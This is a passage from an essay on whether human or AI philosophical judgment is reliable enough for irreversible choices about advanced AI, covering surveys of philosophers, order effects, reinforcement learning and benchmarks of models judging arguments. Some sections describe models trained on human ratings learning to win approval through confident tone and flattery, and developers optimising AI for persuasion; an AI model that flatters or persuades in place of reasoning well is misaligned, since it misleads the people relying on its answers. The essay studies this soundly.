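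Bourget and Chalmers also compared the answers of people who took part in both this survey and an earlier one in 2009. Support for most views moved by less than two percentage points, which they take as some confirmation that philosophers rarely change their minds. (These are net changes, so people who switched in opposite directions cancel out.)

### Verdicts that depend on the order of the questions

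Disagreement would be less worrying if each philosopher's judgments were stable. Psychologists had known for decades that irrelevant details sway ordinary people. But defenders of philosophy could reply that almost nobody had tested trained philosophers, as Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* recounts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested them in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* and found that the order in which philosophers read moral puzzles affected their verdicts about as much as it affected other people's.

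A larger follow-up was better able to detect any benefit of expertise. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated how good or bad the action was in two versions of the trolley problem. In one, someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by switching it to a track where it kills one person. In the other, someone saves the five by pushing a man into the boxcar's path or dropping him there through a trapdoor.

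Among all participants, 24% gave switching and pushing the same rating if they read about switching first, but 45% did if they read about pushing first. So at least a fifth would have answered differently if the order had been reversed. Philosophers showed about the same effect as everyone else. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave the two cases the same rating when switching came first and 56% did when pushing came first. The sample was too small to show that these specialists do worse than other philosophers.

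Wording mattered even more. Participants imagined a disease expected to kill 800 people and chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 and one that had a 25% chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save no one. They also faced a similar choice about a nuclear accident, worded the opposite way, and the order of the two problems was random. Among philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the first problem they read described the options by how many people would die, compared with 32% when it described them by how many would be saved.

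Half of the participants had to wait fifteen seconds before answering and were told to consider other ways of describing the case. This did not reduce the effects, and philosophers who claimed expertise or a stable opinion on these problems did no better.

Some critics have suggested that these shifts are rational. "200 people will be saved" could mean "at least 200", in which case the safe option is better than it looks. But then the wording should affect answers to the second problem a person reads as much as answers to the first, and it affected them less. A reader might also learn something from the first case that justifies changing their view of the second, though it's hard to see what an expert on trolley problems could learn in half a minute.

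The evidence for order effects is weaker for general principles. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases affected whether philosophers later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. Of those who had read about switching first, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of the rest. The follow-up found no such effect, with 59% and 62% endorsing it respectively. Philosophers may be steadier when they write books than when they fill in questionnaires, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that the leading writers on trolley problems would waver like this.

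Even so, the experiments can reveal unreliability that the survey can't, because philosophers who had all read the cases in the same order might have agreed more without being any more reliable. Correcting this particular fault is easy and doesn't take decades, since anyone who knows about it can consider the cases in both orders and distrust a verdict that changes. The influences that nobody has thought to test are more worrying, especially if a permanent decision rests on a few strong intuitions.

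### Why agreement has been slow to come

Chalmers argues in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014) that philosophers have converged on the truth about their big questions much less than mathematicians and natural scientists have about theirs. He takes the questions that a field considered big at some past date and asks how far agreement on them has grown since. He has no survey of philosophers from, say, 1809, so he relies on partial evidence. David Hilbert listed 23 open problems in mathematics in 1900, and by 2014 mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912, and philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of its problems.

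The comparison is a little unfair, since Hilbert chose problems he hoped the new century could solve and Russell was introducing beginners to old puzzles. But Chalmers explains the difference convincingly. Mathematicians and scientists can get from premises that nearly everyone accepts to surprising conclusions, while philosophers usually need at least one premise that an opponent can reject without much embarrassment. So a good argument tends to leave both sides with more sophisticated versions of the views they already held.

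Stoljar's *Is there Progress in Philosophy?* is more optimistic. Descartes' argument that the mind isn't physical relied on the idea that matter is nothing but extension in space. Philosophers and scientists later concluded that matter is something that fills space, so his argument fails and the problem as he posed it is solved. Hume argued that past experience never makes it rational to expect anything of the future, but he assumed that an inference is rational only if its premises guarantee its conclusion, which hardly any philosopher now believes. New problems about consciousness and induction have replaced these, but answers in history and physics also raise new questions. Stoljar also denies that this progress is merely negative, because a paradox is a set of plausible claims that can't all be true, and solving one requires giving something up.

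*Is There Progress in Philosophy? The Case for Taking History Seriously*, a reply to Stoljar, objects that some controversies about the mind have stayed essentially the same since the seventeenth century. Even if Stoljar is right that they have changed, a parliament deciding what to do about digital minds needs an answer to today's question about consciousness, and the refutation of Descartes doesn't provide one.

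Another common defence is that philosophy only looks stuck because questions stop being counted as philosophy once people learn how to answer them. Physics, psychology, logic and economics all started out as parts of philosophy. Chalmers accepts some of this but points out that the new sciences often left the original question unanswered. Psychologists have learned a great deal about the mind without settling how it relates to the body. The history gives some hope that people will find ways to test questions that now look untestable, but no idea of when.

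Disagreement may also hide what philosophers know. *Thinking about Progress*, by Dellsén, Lawler and Norton, reviews several arguments to this effect. One is that philosophers spend their time on what they dispute, so points of agreement attract little notice. Herman Cappelen goes further and denies that progress requires agreement. If one member of a search party finds a gold coin in a haystack, the party has found it, whatever the others believe. But if a hundred searchers each hold up a different coin and nobody can tell gold from brass, the party can't safely spend any of them. People who have to act on philosophical answers are in roughly that position. Philosophers seem to be too, since *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) notes that they divide big questions into small technical ones, as if to build on each other's findings, while many doubt that anyone should settle a philosophical belief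 on an expert's word.

Professional philosophers may be the wrong people to ask. By Dai's account, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, thought that academics were bad at philosophy and that AI researchers could solve the necessary problems along the way. Dai agrees that academic philosophy has faults but thinks the problems are hard. Another participant in the same discussion argued that philosophers had lacked the right tools, which theoretical computer science now supplies. Someone else suspected that formal versions of the problems would leave out whatever made people care about them. Dai's years of work on decision theory are slight evidence that technical skill isn't enough.

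Slow progress in philosophy is a good reason to expect that the big questions will still be open if advanced AI arrives soon. It also makes a pause less attractive, since another twenty years may not be enough either. Chalmers takes seriously the possibility that humans aren't intelligent enough to answer these questions, though he doesn't think anyone currently knows whether this is true. If it is, extra time would help only if people or their successors became more intelligent.

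### Unfamiliar cases and social rewards

The survey and the experiments concern questions that philosophers have already studied, but advanced AI will raise stranger ones. People learn to make moral judgments in a world where everybody has one body, takes years to grow up and dies once. Someone who is very good at dividing a meal fairly may have no useful sense of how to divide votes among a million copies of the same voter. Physicists could discover by experiment that everyday intuitions about motion fail at speeds close to that of light, but no experiment reveals that a moral intuition has stopped working.

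Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, discuss a more sweeping version of this worry. If you learned that someone had given you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, you would lose your reason for holding that belief, though it might still be true by luck. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection is like that pill, since it favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are extremely controversial. Some critics object that they would also undermine too many of our other beliefs.

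The narrower worry about unfamiliar cases doesn't depend on any theory of evolution, and it affects some judgments more than others. "Suffering is bad" probably still holds for digital minds, but "one person, one vote" may not.

The desire for social status is another reason to distrust human philosophical judgment. People gain friends, jobs and respect by holding the moral views their group admires, and they may come to hold those views sincerely. Dai thinks concern for status is a major part of how human morality works and helps hold society together, so he doubts people could safely get rid of it. Mathematicians want status too, but a proof has to be right to earn it for long, whereas in philosophy a clever or fashionable argument may earn as much status as a correct one.

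Chalmers gives an example from philosophy. Many philosophers used to distinguish sentences that are true because of what their words mean, such as "bachelors are unmarried", from sentences that are true because of how the world is. After W. V. Quine attacked the distinction in a famous paper, it was unpopular for decades. Chalmers suspects this was partly because of Quine's position in the profession and his influence on graduate students. In the 2020 survey, 63% of respondents accepted the distinction or leaned toward it. The quality of the arguments may explain some of this history, but probably not all of it. Nobody seems to have measured how much of moral belief depends on status, so this reason for distrust rests more on plausible examples than on data. It would matter more if AI systems learned to exploit people's wish for approval.

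### Whether more philosophy would make things worse

One of Dai's critics agrees that people often reason badly about values but thinks philosophy is frequently to blame. The critic believes that intellectuals and other elites have historically been the most fervent believers in communism, libertarianism and religion, while most ordinary supporters took the doctrine less seriously. If so, committing too early to a detailed system of values is a typical mistake of educated people. The critic suggests that the world may need less philosophy, comparing it to technology for deflecting asteroids, which could save the Earth but could also steer an asteroid into it. In the critic's view, simple rules such as "don't kill people" and "protect free speech" have a better record, even though nobody can fully explain why they work.

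Dai replied that the critic was confusing careful philosophy with the loose thinking that has usually gone by that name. He blames careless philosophy for social Darwinism, for the attempt to turn China from a monarchy into a democratic republic almost overnight, and for AI companies racing each other to save the world. He credits careful philosophy with teaching people not to infer that something is good because it is natural, and with making many AI researchers doubtful about programming one true morality into a machine. But he concedes that a little more philosophy can make people worse before it makes them better, and he doesn't try to push random people into it.

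The critic then asked who counts as careful. Academic philosophers did not, in the critic's view, and even the community Yudkowsky led, which prided itself on careful thinking, had seriously misjudged AI. By Dai's own account, Yudkowsky's institute spent years planning to win a race to build the first human-level AI and make it friendly, a plan Dai had warned would probably backfire. If philosophy counts as careful only when it turns out well, then careful philosophy is harmless by definition, and nobody can tell in advance whether they are doing it.

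This is a fair challenge, though both of them are choosing examples that suit their case. Jeremy Bentham was as devoted to his system as anyone, and it led him to insist in 1789 that the suffering of animals matters. Nobody has counted how often philosophical systems have helped or hurt. The dispute doesn't undermine the second premise, since both sides think people reason badly about values, but it casts doubt on the fifth. If extra years or grants mostly produced more confident system-builders, the answers would get worse. Research on when to distrust a philosophical argument seems less likely to have that effect than research that promotes a particular moral theory.

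### The argument applied to itself

Dai's case for delay is a long philosophical argument, and most of it can't be checked by experiment. If humans can't be trusted with such arguments, it seems odd to trust this one as a reason to hold back a technology that could save many lives. Dai has also said that he perhaps did not argue hard enough against the idea that decision theory was the central philosophical problem for AI safety, because that idea made his own interests look important. Someone could suspect that he doesn't question the importance of metaphilosophy enough for the same reason.

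Part of the answer is that it's easier to see that a method is unreliable than to use it to find the right answer. If two thermometers in the same glass of water differ by ten degrees, anyone can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the temperature. The second premise likewise claims that a method is unreliable, and much of the evidence for it comes from surveys and experiments that other people can repeat.

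Caution also needs weaker premises than an irreversible act does. Dale and Saad imagine an engineer deciding which values to give an AI. Her values happen to be correct, but she has misleading evidence for an argument that all human values are mistaken. Intuitively, they say, it isn't true that she should build her values in. Even an unsound argument can be a reason to hold back if the person has good grounds to take it seriously.

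Let *p* be the chance of answering a question correctly now and *q* the chance after a delay. Let *V* be how much better the right answer is than the wrong one, and *c* the loss from delaying. Waiting is worthwhile if (*q* − *p*) × *V* is greater than *c*. If *V* is 100 and the delay raises the chance from 60% to 70%, waiting is worthwhile as long as *c* is less than 10. We can use this formula without knowing which answer is right, and in that sense the case for caution does need less than the case for acting.

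The argument for delay depends on human philosophical judgment being too unreliable for permanent choices now but good enough to improve. If it were hopeless, waiting would gain nothing. Dale and Saad describe a similar problem. A person who decides that all human values are mistaken might tell an AI to follow whatever moral theory is true, but choosing that instruction is also a value judgment, so the same doubt applies to it.

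The other two quantities also depend on disputed philosophy. Estimating *c* requires weighing people who would die during a delay against people who might live better lives centuries later, and moral theories disagree about how to do that. Waiting is also not fully reversible, because deaths during a pause are permanent.

So the reply works well when restraint means giving up little. Declining to build one moral theory permanently into a powerful AI sacrifices little, so even a modest chance that the theory is wrong is reason enough to decline. A halt of several decades would sacrifice far more, and its defenders need some evidence that *q* would be much higher than *p* by the end of it.

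## Why AI may be worse at philosophy than at mathematics and science

The third premise is that AI isn't yet reliable on questions such as population ethics and consciousness, and won't become so by default. This matters because if human judgment is too unreliable for permanent choices, people may hope to rely on AI instead, especially now that models solve mathematical problems that defeated experts for decades. Developers might still make AI good at philosophy by working on it directly, but they shouldn't expect improvements in coding and theorem proving to be enough.

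### Training without an answer key

A language model first learns to predict a huge amount of text, including a good deal of philosophy, much of it bad. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did in the successful attempts. Suppose a model tries a maths problem a hundred times and gets it right three times. A program can identify those three by comparing each attempt with the known answer, or by checking each line of a proof. After many thousands of problems, the model is much better at mathematics, even if nobody can say exactly what it learned.

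Suppose the question is whether it's wrong to create a mind that enjoys its own servitude. No program can pick out the three best answers. The developers can ask people to rate all hundred, or train a second model to predict people's ratings, and then reward the answers with high scores. This teaches the model to write answers that people approve of. A good argument raises an answer's score, because raters can often spot a bad one, but so do a confident tone, a conclusion the rater already believed and a little flattery.

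Suppose, as a toy example, that each rating is the sum of an argument's quality and its persuasiveness, that the two are independent and follow bell curves, and that persuasiveness varies twice as widely as quality. Rewarding high ratings then raises both, in proportion to the squares of their spreads. Quality's share is 1² ÷ (1² + 2²), so only a fifth of the gain in ratings comes from better philosophy. The philosophy improves, but anyone who goes by the ratings will think it has improved five times as much as it has. Mathematics mostly avoids this problem because a proof checker's verdict doesn't depend on how persuasive a proof is.

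The choice of raters also matters. If a model is asked how to tell whether something is true, it might recommend evidence and logic. Most philosophers at English-speaking universities would find that sensible, but an admirer of Jacques Derrida might say it wasn't philosophy at all. Their judgments would be reversed for an answer in Derrida's style. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) adds that heavily training models to please users may make them worse judges of arguments, and that safety training may make them reluctant to question widely accepted ideas, which philosophers have to do.

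Checking a proof is easier than finding one, but this isn't true of every kind of answer. Confirming that a chess move is the best one can take as much work as finding it, because a player may have to consider every reply, and every reply to those replies. Checking a philosophical argument could be similar if a good argument must survive every objection, including those nobody has made yet.

Still, philosophy has some checks. A rater can see that a conclusion doesn't follow or that an objection is irrelevant. If Alice defends utilitarianism only for worlds with finitely many people, an objection about infinite amounts of happiness doesn't apply to her view, and people who disagree about utilitarianism can agree on that. Cooper and colleagues build on this idea, as do several proposals for training AI to do better philosophy. These checks expose bad steps, but they don't settle which of several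 plausible premises to give up when every step is valid, as in Parfit's argument about enormous populations.

Companies also have a stronger financial incentive to develop AI's technical skill, because they can find out within days whether an AI programmer's software works but may never find out whether an AI moral philosopher's theory is right. They would pay more for philosophical skill if unsettled questions began to delay something profitable, such as the sale of digital companions that might be conscious. But they would need an answer that customers and regulators accept, and a persuasive answer might be enough even if it were wrong.

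All this makes it plausible that AI will lag in philosophy, but doesn't show that the lag will last. Dai has described his specific reasons for expecting AI to be bad at philosophy as not very strong. He mainly argues that anyone who dismisses the problem needs to be highly confident that AI, or people working with it, will find philosophy easy, and he doesn't see how anyone could be that confident today.

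### Badly drawn hands

In January 2024 Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compared AI philosophy with a long-standing complaint about image generators, that they draw hands badly. Stable Diffusion, which Dai was using, produced beautiful landscapes but gave people four or six fingers on a hand, or two thumbs. The explanations he collected were that hands take many poses, are often half hidden and fill only a small part of most photographs, and that developers hadn't gathered enough good pictures of them. One of the more effective remedies was to add "hands" to the list of things the picture should not contain, which produced fewer but better hands.

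Dai thought people would eventually solve the problem with hands, because developers can take more photographs, they understand the anatomy, and anyone can recognise a bad hand at a glance. Much as with hands, good examples of philosophy are scarce, bad ones are plentiful, and together they make up a small part of the training data. But nobody can quickly produce more good philosophy, explain what makes it good, or see at a glance whether a model has done it well.

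Dai later reported that image models had become much better at drawing hands, as he had expected, but that leading language models of the time still couldn't count fingers. He showed them a picture with eight fingers in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all answered ten, and ChatGPT 4o answered twelve. Those models date from around early 2025, and counting fingers is a different task from drawing them, so the results are weak evidence about today's systems. The improvement in drawing doesn't count against Dai, because he had chosen hands as the easier case, in which people can see the mistakes.

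One reader doubted that hands were worse than the rest of the picture. The landscapes might be just as wrong, the reader suggested, because people notice a sixth finger more readily than a misplaced branch. Dai replied that a human artist who could paint such landscapes would get the number of fingers right. The reader may still have been right, which would make the comparison more worrying, because an essay on population ethics could also have mistakes throughout that hardly anyone can notice.

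### AI's record in the two fields

Justin Weinberg, who runs Daily Nous, a news site for the philosophy profession, reports in *Those OpenAI Math Results* (2026) that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October containing 337 results on open mathematical problems. The release followed a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The average result took about three hours of computing. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz thought the manuscripts were so badly written that nobody could read them without help from an AI, but that people had a lot to learn from them.

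Other people and programs can check a proof even if it is badly written, but an unreadable essay that correctly concluded that flies are conscious would give nobody a reason to believe its conclusion. There is no comparable list of philosophical problems that AI has settled, and philosophers have no agreed way to tell whether it has settled one.

Even in mathematics, AI may lag at whatever is hardest to check. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, had heard that AI-generated proofs contain fewer ideas that mathematicians can reuse, so models might use up the available conjectures without adding many new ideas. He wasn't sure this was accurate, or that it would stay true for more than a few months. It would make sense, though, because a proof checker gives a correct proof the same reward whether or not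 its ideas can be reused.

The most informative test of models' philosophical skill so far is whether they can judge arguments. Cooper and colleagues collected 951 critiques of short texts on ethics, decision theory, the mind, AI safety and other subjects. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques for overall quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and five other people rated fewer.

One of the texts contains an argument that is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection is mistaken because the premise only reports a belief, just as "Tom believes in ghosts" doesn't imply that there are any. The moral claim is in the second premise,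 because calling all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true means endorsing her moral ones. Three human raters scored the critique at or close to zero, but Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 called it excellent and gave it 0.9.

The researchers scored each model on pairs of critiques of the same text. Whenever a model did not rank a pair in the same order as Cooper, it lost points equal to the difference between her ratings.

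| Judge | Average loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.158 |
| Random guessing | 0.173 |

Random guessing should get about half of the pairs wrong. GPT-5's loss was slightly less than half that of random guessing, so it got roughly 23% of the pairs wrong, weighting larger mistakes more heavily. The models' ranking also broadly matched their abilities in other areas. This is evidence against the third premise, since it suggests that models gain some philosophical skill as they improve generally.

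Another of their results points the other way. Letting a model reason at length before answering has been a major source of recent progress in mathematics and coding, but it made little difference here. Claude Opus 4.1's loss fell from 0.090 to 0.086, Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stayed at 0.111. The margins of error are about 0.02, so both changes could be noise. The researchers' best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on problems whose answers are easy to check, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy.

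That is close to what the third premise predicts, but the evidence is thin. OpenAI's o3, which always reasons before answering, did much better than GPT-4.1, which doesn't, with a loss of 0.094 against 0.127, though the two models may differ in other ways. The researchers also warn that a model could score well by recognising style, because the long critiques they wrote were almost always strong, while the model-written ones were more often weak. The test used 2025 models and is already old, so someone should repeat it with current ones to see whether extra reasoning still fails to help.

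An earlier dataset by Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) covers variants of Newcomb's problem, the puzzle about a predictor and two boxes. Some of its questions have uncontroversial answers, such as what a particular decision theory recommends. Others are about which choice the model favours. Models that did better on the first kind tended to give answers more favourable to evidential decision theory, which recommends taking one box. More philosophers favour taking both boxes than taking one. The models may have picked up on something that many philosophers have missed, or they may have acquired a preference from their training. The dataset can't distinguish these explanations because the second kind of question has no answer key.

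Other tests use expert opinion as the answer key. For *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), three law-trained annotators answered fourteen questions about the legal philosophy in each of 220 American court opinions. A model that agrees with them can probably identify what a judge thinks law is, but may be unable to tell whether the judge is right. *From Text to Discovery* (2026) describes an older experiment in which experts could tell text by the early language model GPT-3 from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett more often than chance, but less reliably than expected. Since few people would trust GPT-3 with a moral decision, this mostly shows that imitating a good philosopher's writing is easier than doing good philosophy.

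### AI-written philosophy in print

In July 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article that Claude had mostly written. Goldstein explains in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that he supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected some errors, working with Claude "the way a heavy-handed supervisor writes with a PhD student". The journal knew about Claude's role, and Linacre (2026) reports in *Philosophically speaking* that it published the article to start a debate about scholarship. The case shows that Claude can write publishable philosophy under close supervision, but not that it can choose a thesis worth defending or that the article would have passed an ordinary anonymous review.

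Other philosophers have been less open about using AI. In *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (Daily Nous, 2026), Maximilian Noichl of Utrecht University estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. The figure depends on the detection software and on how many false positives one accepts. It also doesn't show how much of the philosophy AI did, since an author may have only asked a model to tidy a paragraph.

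Opinions vary on how good current models are at philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog puts them above most undergraduates but below PhD students. Eric Schwitzgebel's experiments showed how easily the order of questions sways philosophers, but he still thinks that human experts think "differently and better than LLMs". *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026) describes a three-year study in which sixteen philosophy scholars rated anonymised answers and gave interviews. As the scholars got to know the technology, they gave it more credit for formal competence but drew sharper boundaries around what they counted as real philosophical thinking. Without an agreed test, it's hard to say whether they had learned where the models fall short or had moved the boundary to keep the models out.

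The first AI Philosophy Competition may soon give better evidence of how well AI can do philosophy. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley of the National University of Singapore organised it, with funding from Forethought. Entrants could submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic, written mainly by AI with at most some human guidance, and had to explain in a methodology report how they produced each one. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and John Hawthorne. The top three essays win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and another $5,000 is available for creative methods. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

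Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) notes that the panel leans toward technical areas of philosophy, where one might expect language models to do better. A win for an essay in formal epistemology, which studies belief with the tools of probability and logic, would be little evidence that AI can be trusted on digital minds. All the entries are mainly AI-written, so the ranking alone won't show how the best of them compares with good human work. The method reports may be more useful than the ranking. If the best essays came from entrants who discarded hundreds of drafts, much of the philosophical judgment was still human.

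### Whether philosophy is a special case

Timothy Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, thinks philosophers exaggerate how unusual their subject is. He considers philosophy a science, though not a natural one, and thinks it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. Theoretical physics, on his view, may have more in common with philosophy than with experimental physics. He also thinks philosophy doesn't depend on rare visionaries, since thousands of researchers of varying ability add to it bit by bit.

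*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, considers what this would mean for AI. If the methods overlap, an AI that can do the other sciences should be able to do philosophy. If progress comes in small steps, thousands of copies of a model could work on different parts of a problem at once. The post still sides tentatively with Dai, who finds it suspicious that the same AI methods would work equally well for philosophy and the other sciences.

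Dai challenges Williamson to produce a theory of philosophy as good as our theories of mathematics and science. Mathematicians have formal logic and set theory, and scientists have, at least in outline, the method for weighing hypotheses that first attracted Dai to probability. These accounts have serious gaps, but nobody has anything remotely like them for philosophy.

This is a fair point about how well people understand philosophy, but it doesn't settle how well AI will do it. Scientists made discoveries for centuries before anyone formalised their reasoning, and today's models learned from examples and feedback without following a formal theory of science. In mathematics, formal logic gives AI a way to check proofs. So the more important difference is probably feedback. If an AI has false beliefs about metal fatigue, the aircraft it designs will crash and expose the error, but an AI could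 populate a galaxy according to false beliefs about population ethics without ever getting a result that contradicts them.

Williamson could therefore be right about philosophy even if AI still lags at it. The sciences he compares it with vary widely in how quickly mistakes are found, and AI has advanced fastest where mistakes show up at once. If models also become very good at parts of science where decisive tests take decades, that would be a stronger reason than success at proving theorems to expect them to become good at philosophy.

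Bentham's Bulldog offers a different reason for optimism, which is that a sufficiently intelligent AI would perhaps become good at philosophy as a side effect. Natural selection made people intelligent because intelligence helped them survive and reproduce, and they turned out to be able to do philosophy, even though solving Newcomb's problem was never rewarded. They also know things that nobody can check, such as that stars continue to exist after they pass beyond the part of the universe we can see. Bentham's Bulldog gives odds of about 60% that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, but is unsure whether superintelligence would bring this ability by default. Careful reasoning might only make an AI's beliefs more consistent, without correcting any mistaken assumptions they started from.

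The analogy with evolution has a further weakness: evolution's side effect was human philosophical judgment, which the second premise distrusts. AIs that matched this judgment, or did somewhat better, would be valuable to philosophers but could still disagree about consciousness about as much as philosophers do. Bentham's Bulldog accepts something like this, and thinks that merely improved versions of current models would probably still miss most of the future's possible value, though they would make more sensible decisions than people otherwise would.

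One clear advantage philosophy has over most sciences is that it rarely needs experiments. An AI may have to wait years for the results of a drug trial, however clever it is, but it can think about Newcomb's problem as fast as its hardware allows. Philosophy might therefore move faster than biology during an intelligence explosion. But speed helps only if the AI can tell good arguments from bad ones, since otherwise it will produce bad ones faster. Even a modest lag behind science could matter. If science ran at twenty times its normal pace for a decade and philosophy at fifteen times, people would have to handle two centuries of new technology with a century and a half of new philosophy.

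Dai and Williamson both treat philosophy as an attempt to build general theories. Ludwig Wittgenstein, in both his early and late work, thought its proper task was to clarify language and expose confusion. If he was right, language models are already well suited to philosophy, since people use them largely to clarify and criticise text, and companies have good reason to keep improving them at it. Without proposing any theory, an assistant would make many people wiser if it pointed out whenever they used "free" in two senses.

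Part of this is probably true whatever philosophy's proper task is, because many disputes do rest on ambiguity. But the question about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs required understanding what a sentence means, and one of the best models of 2025 got it badly wrong. More importantly, some questions remain open even after their terms are clarified. A government could define "conscious" as carefully as it likes and still not know whether a given program is in pain.

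One of Dai's readers objected that people would notice if AI was bad at philosophy. Just as nobody would employ an AI as a mathematician if they knew it couldn't do mathematics, the reader argued, people are unlikely to hand power to an AI they know is bad at philosophy. If the problem is that bad philosophy can look good, so can bad economic policy, and the reader thought researchers should therefore work on the general problem of rewarding AI for honest and competent answers.

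Dai replied that people can probably recover from bad economic policies, whereas some philosophical mistakes may be permanent. He also expects developers to optimise AIs for persuasion, which would leave people with little defence against bad arguments that sound good. The reader is right that this is a special case of a wider problem, and a general solution would help a lot. But the comparison with mathematicians works only if people can tell when an AI is incompetent, which is much easier in mathematics than in philosophy.

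For now, many readers are wary of philosophy written by AI. One wrote at Daily Nous that they had given half-finished papers to Claude and found some of the resulting arguments hard to follow. This reader had always assumed that a difficult passage by a human author made sense and would be worth the effort, but did not have that confidence in Claude. Dai worries that if models come to seem much better at philosophy than they are, many more people will trust them, and it could be hard to change those people's minds.

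## Proposals for making AI good at philosophy

Even if AI won't become good at philosophy by default, developers might be able to make it good on purpose. If they could do this without first solving metaphilosophy, much of the case for delay would no longer hold. Nobody has fully carried out any of the main proposals, so the debate is mostly about their assumptions.

### A theory of philosophy or a copy of philosophers

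Dai's comparison of philosophy to a machine that keeps revising its output also suggests two ways to automate it. Someone who depended on such a machine to solve important problems would want to take it apart, learn how it works and build more. For philosophy, this means giving an AI an explicit theory of philosophical reasoning that its builders understand. The other way is to train a model on the machine's visible output, such as books, papers and debates, until the model's output looks similar.

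The designers of a pocket calculator can prove that it carries digits correctly, whereas a schoolchild who has copied a thousand worked sums may get all of those right and still make mistakes with longer numbers.

One reader of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggested that a reasoner feels confused when new evidence makes its beliefs less concentrated, which could be a small piece of an explicit theory. Someone who has seen a coin land heads a thousand times is nearly sure that it always will. A single tail leaves several explanations open, so the person stops betting heavily and tries to learn more. An engineer could program this, but it covers only noticing a puzzle. Someone who is confused about whether a program can suffer doesn't know what further evidence would help. AI Impacts' more ambitious *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* offers candidate definitions of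 both terms and a tentative formalisation, and describes the lack of such definitions as the main obstacle to automating philosophy.

The explicit route is dangerous because the theory may be wrong. An AI would apply a flawed theory consistently to every question it faced, including many that its builders never thought of. The builders could inspect the theory, but they would have to judge it by the same philosophical intuitions it was meant to improve on. A commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* argues that philosophy may be harder to formalise than mathematics, because geometers define points and lines and then stop arguing about them, while philosophers have to keep arguing about their basic concepts. An AI that took its definitions as fixed would be assuming answers to some of those arguments from the start.

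The learned route needs no theory, but it has the weaknesses Dai pointed out: part of human philosophy is missing from the training data, and nobody can properly test a copy of something they don't understand. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how copies can diverge. Two models with identical training in good behaviour can adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they were exposed to beforehand. The researchers knew about the difference because they had created it, but a company might not know that its training data contained something similar.

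### Competence as a side effect of intelligence

The least demanding proposal is to keep making AI more intelligent and expect philosophical skill to follow. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, thinks that sufficiently advanced AIs will probably be capable of it eventually. An AI that is better than humans at everything is by definition better at philosophy, but AIs that are better at most things, and not necessarily at philosophy, may well come first. Carlsmith accepts that the timing could matter, because people will rely on these earlier systems for safety research.

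In a comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai wrote that if AIs overtake people in most areas but lag in philosophy, it would seem to be too late to stop. He later noted a slim possibility of avoiding this, if the AIs themselves realise that they are bad at philosophy and understand what follows from it. He expects them to lack this insight by default too, but thinks it may be somewhat easier to provide. Developers could at least test for part of it, for example by checking whether a model can detect that its verdict on a trolley problem depends on which version it is given first.

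*Can AI do philosophy?* by Bentham's Bulldog gives a 60% chance that it is possible to build AIs that get important moral questions right. The estimate has no date and doesn't depend on any particular method, so it isn't the chance that philosophical skill will simply follow from intelligence. It leaves out whether anyone will build such an AI before the important decisions are made, and whether people will listen to it. If each of these had a 50% chance, the chance of people getting the right answers and using them would be only 15%. The essay also claims, more modestly and more plausibly, that AIs which miss the right answers will probably still come closer to them than humans do.

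One worry is that some philosophical knowledge requires experience. An AI that has never felt pain might be unable to see for itself why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AIs will probably pick up human intuitions from human writing, and that if this isn't enough, people should build conscious AIs to do the moral thinking. But following that advice requires knowing which AIs are conscious, which is one of the questions people most want help with.

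### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog also describes an "escalating ladder" that starts with human philosophers. They design tests, grade AIs' philosophical work, and help developers improve the AIs until some are better at philosophy than most of the graders. Those AIs grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. At every stage the graders score the quality of the reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusion, so a Kantian can give full marks to an AI that defends utilitarianism.

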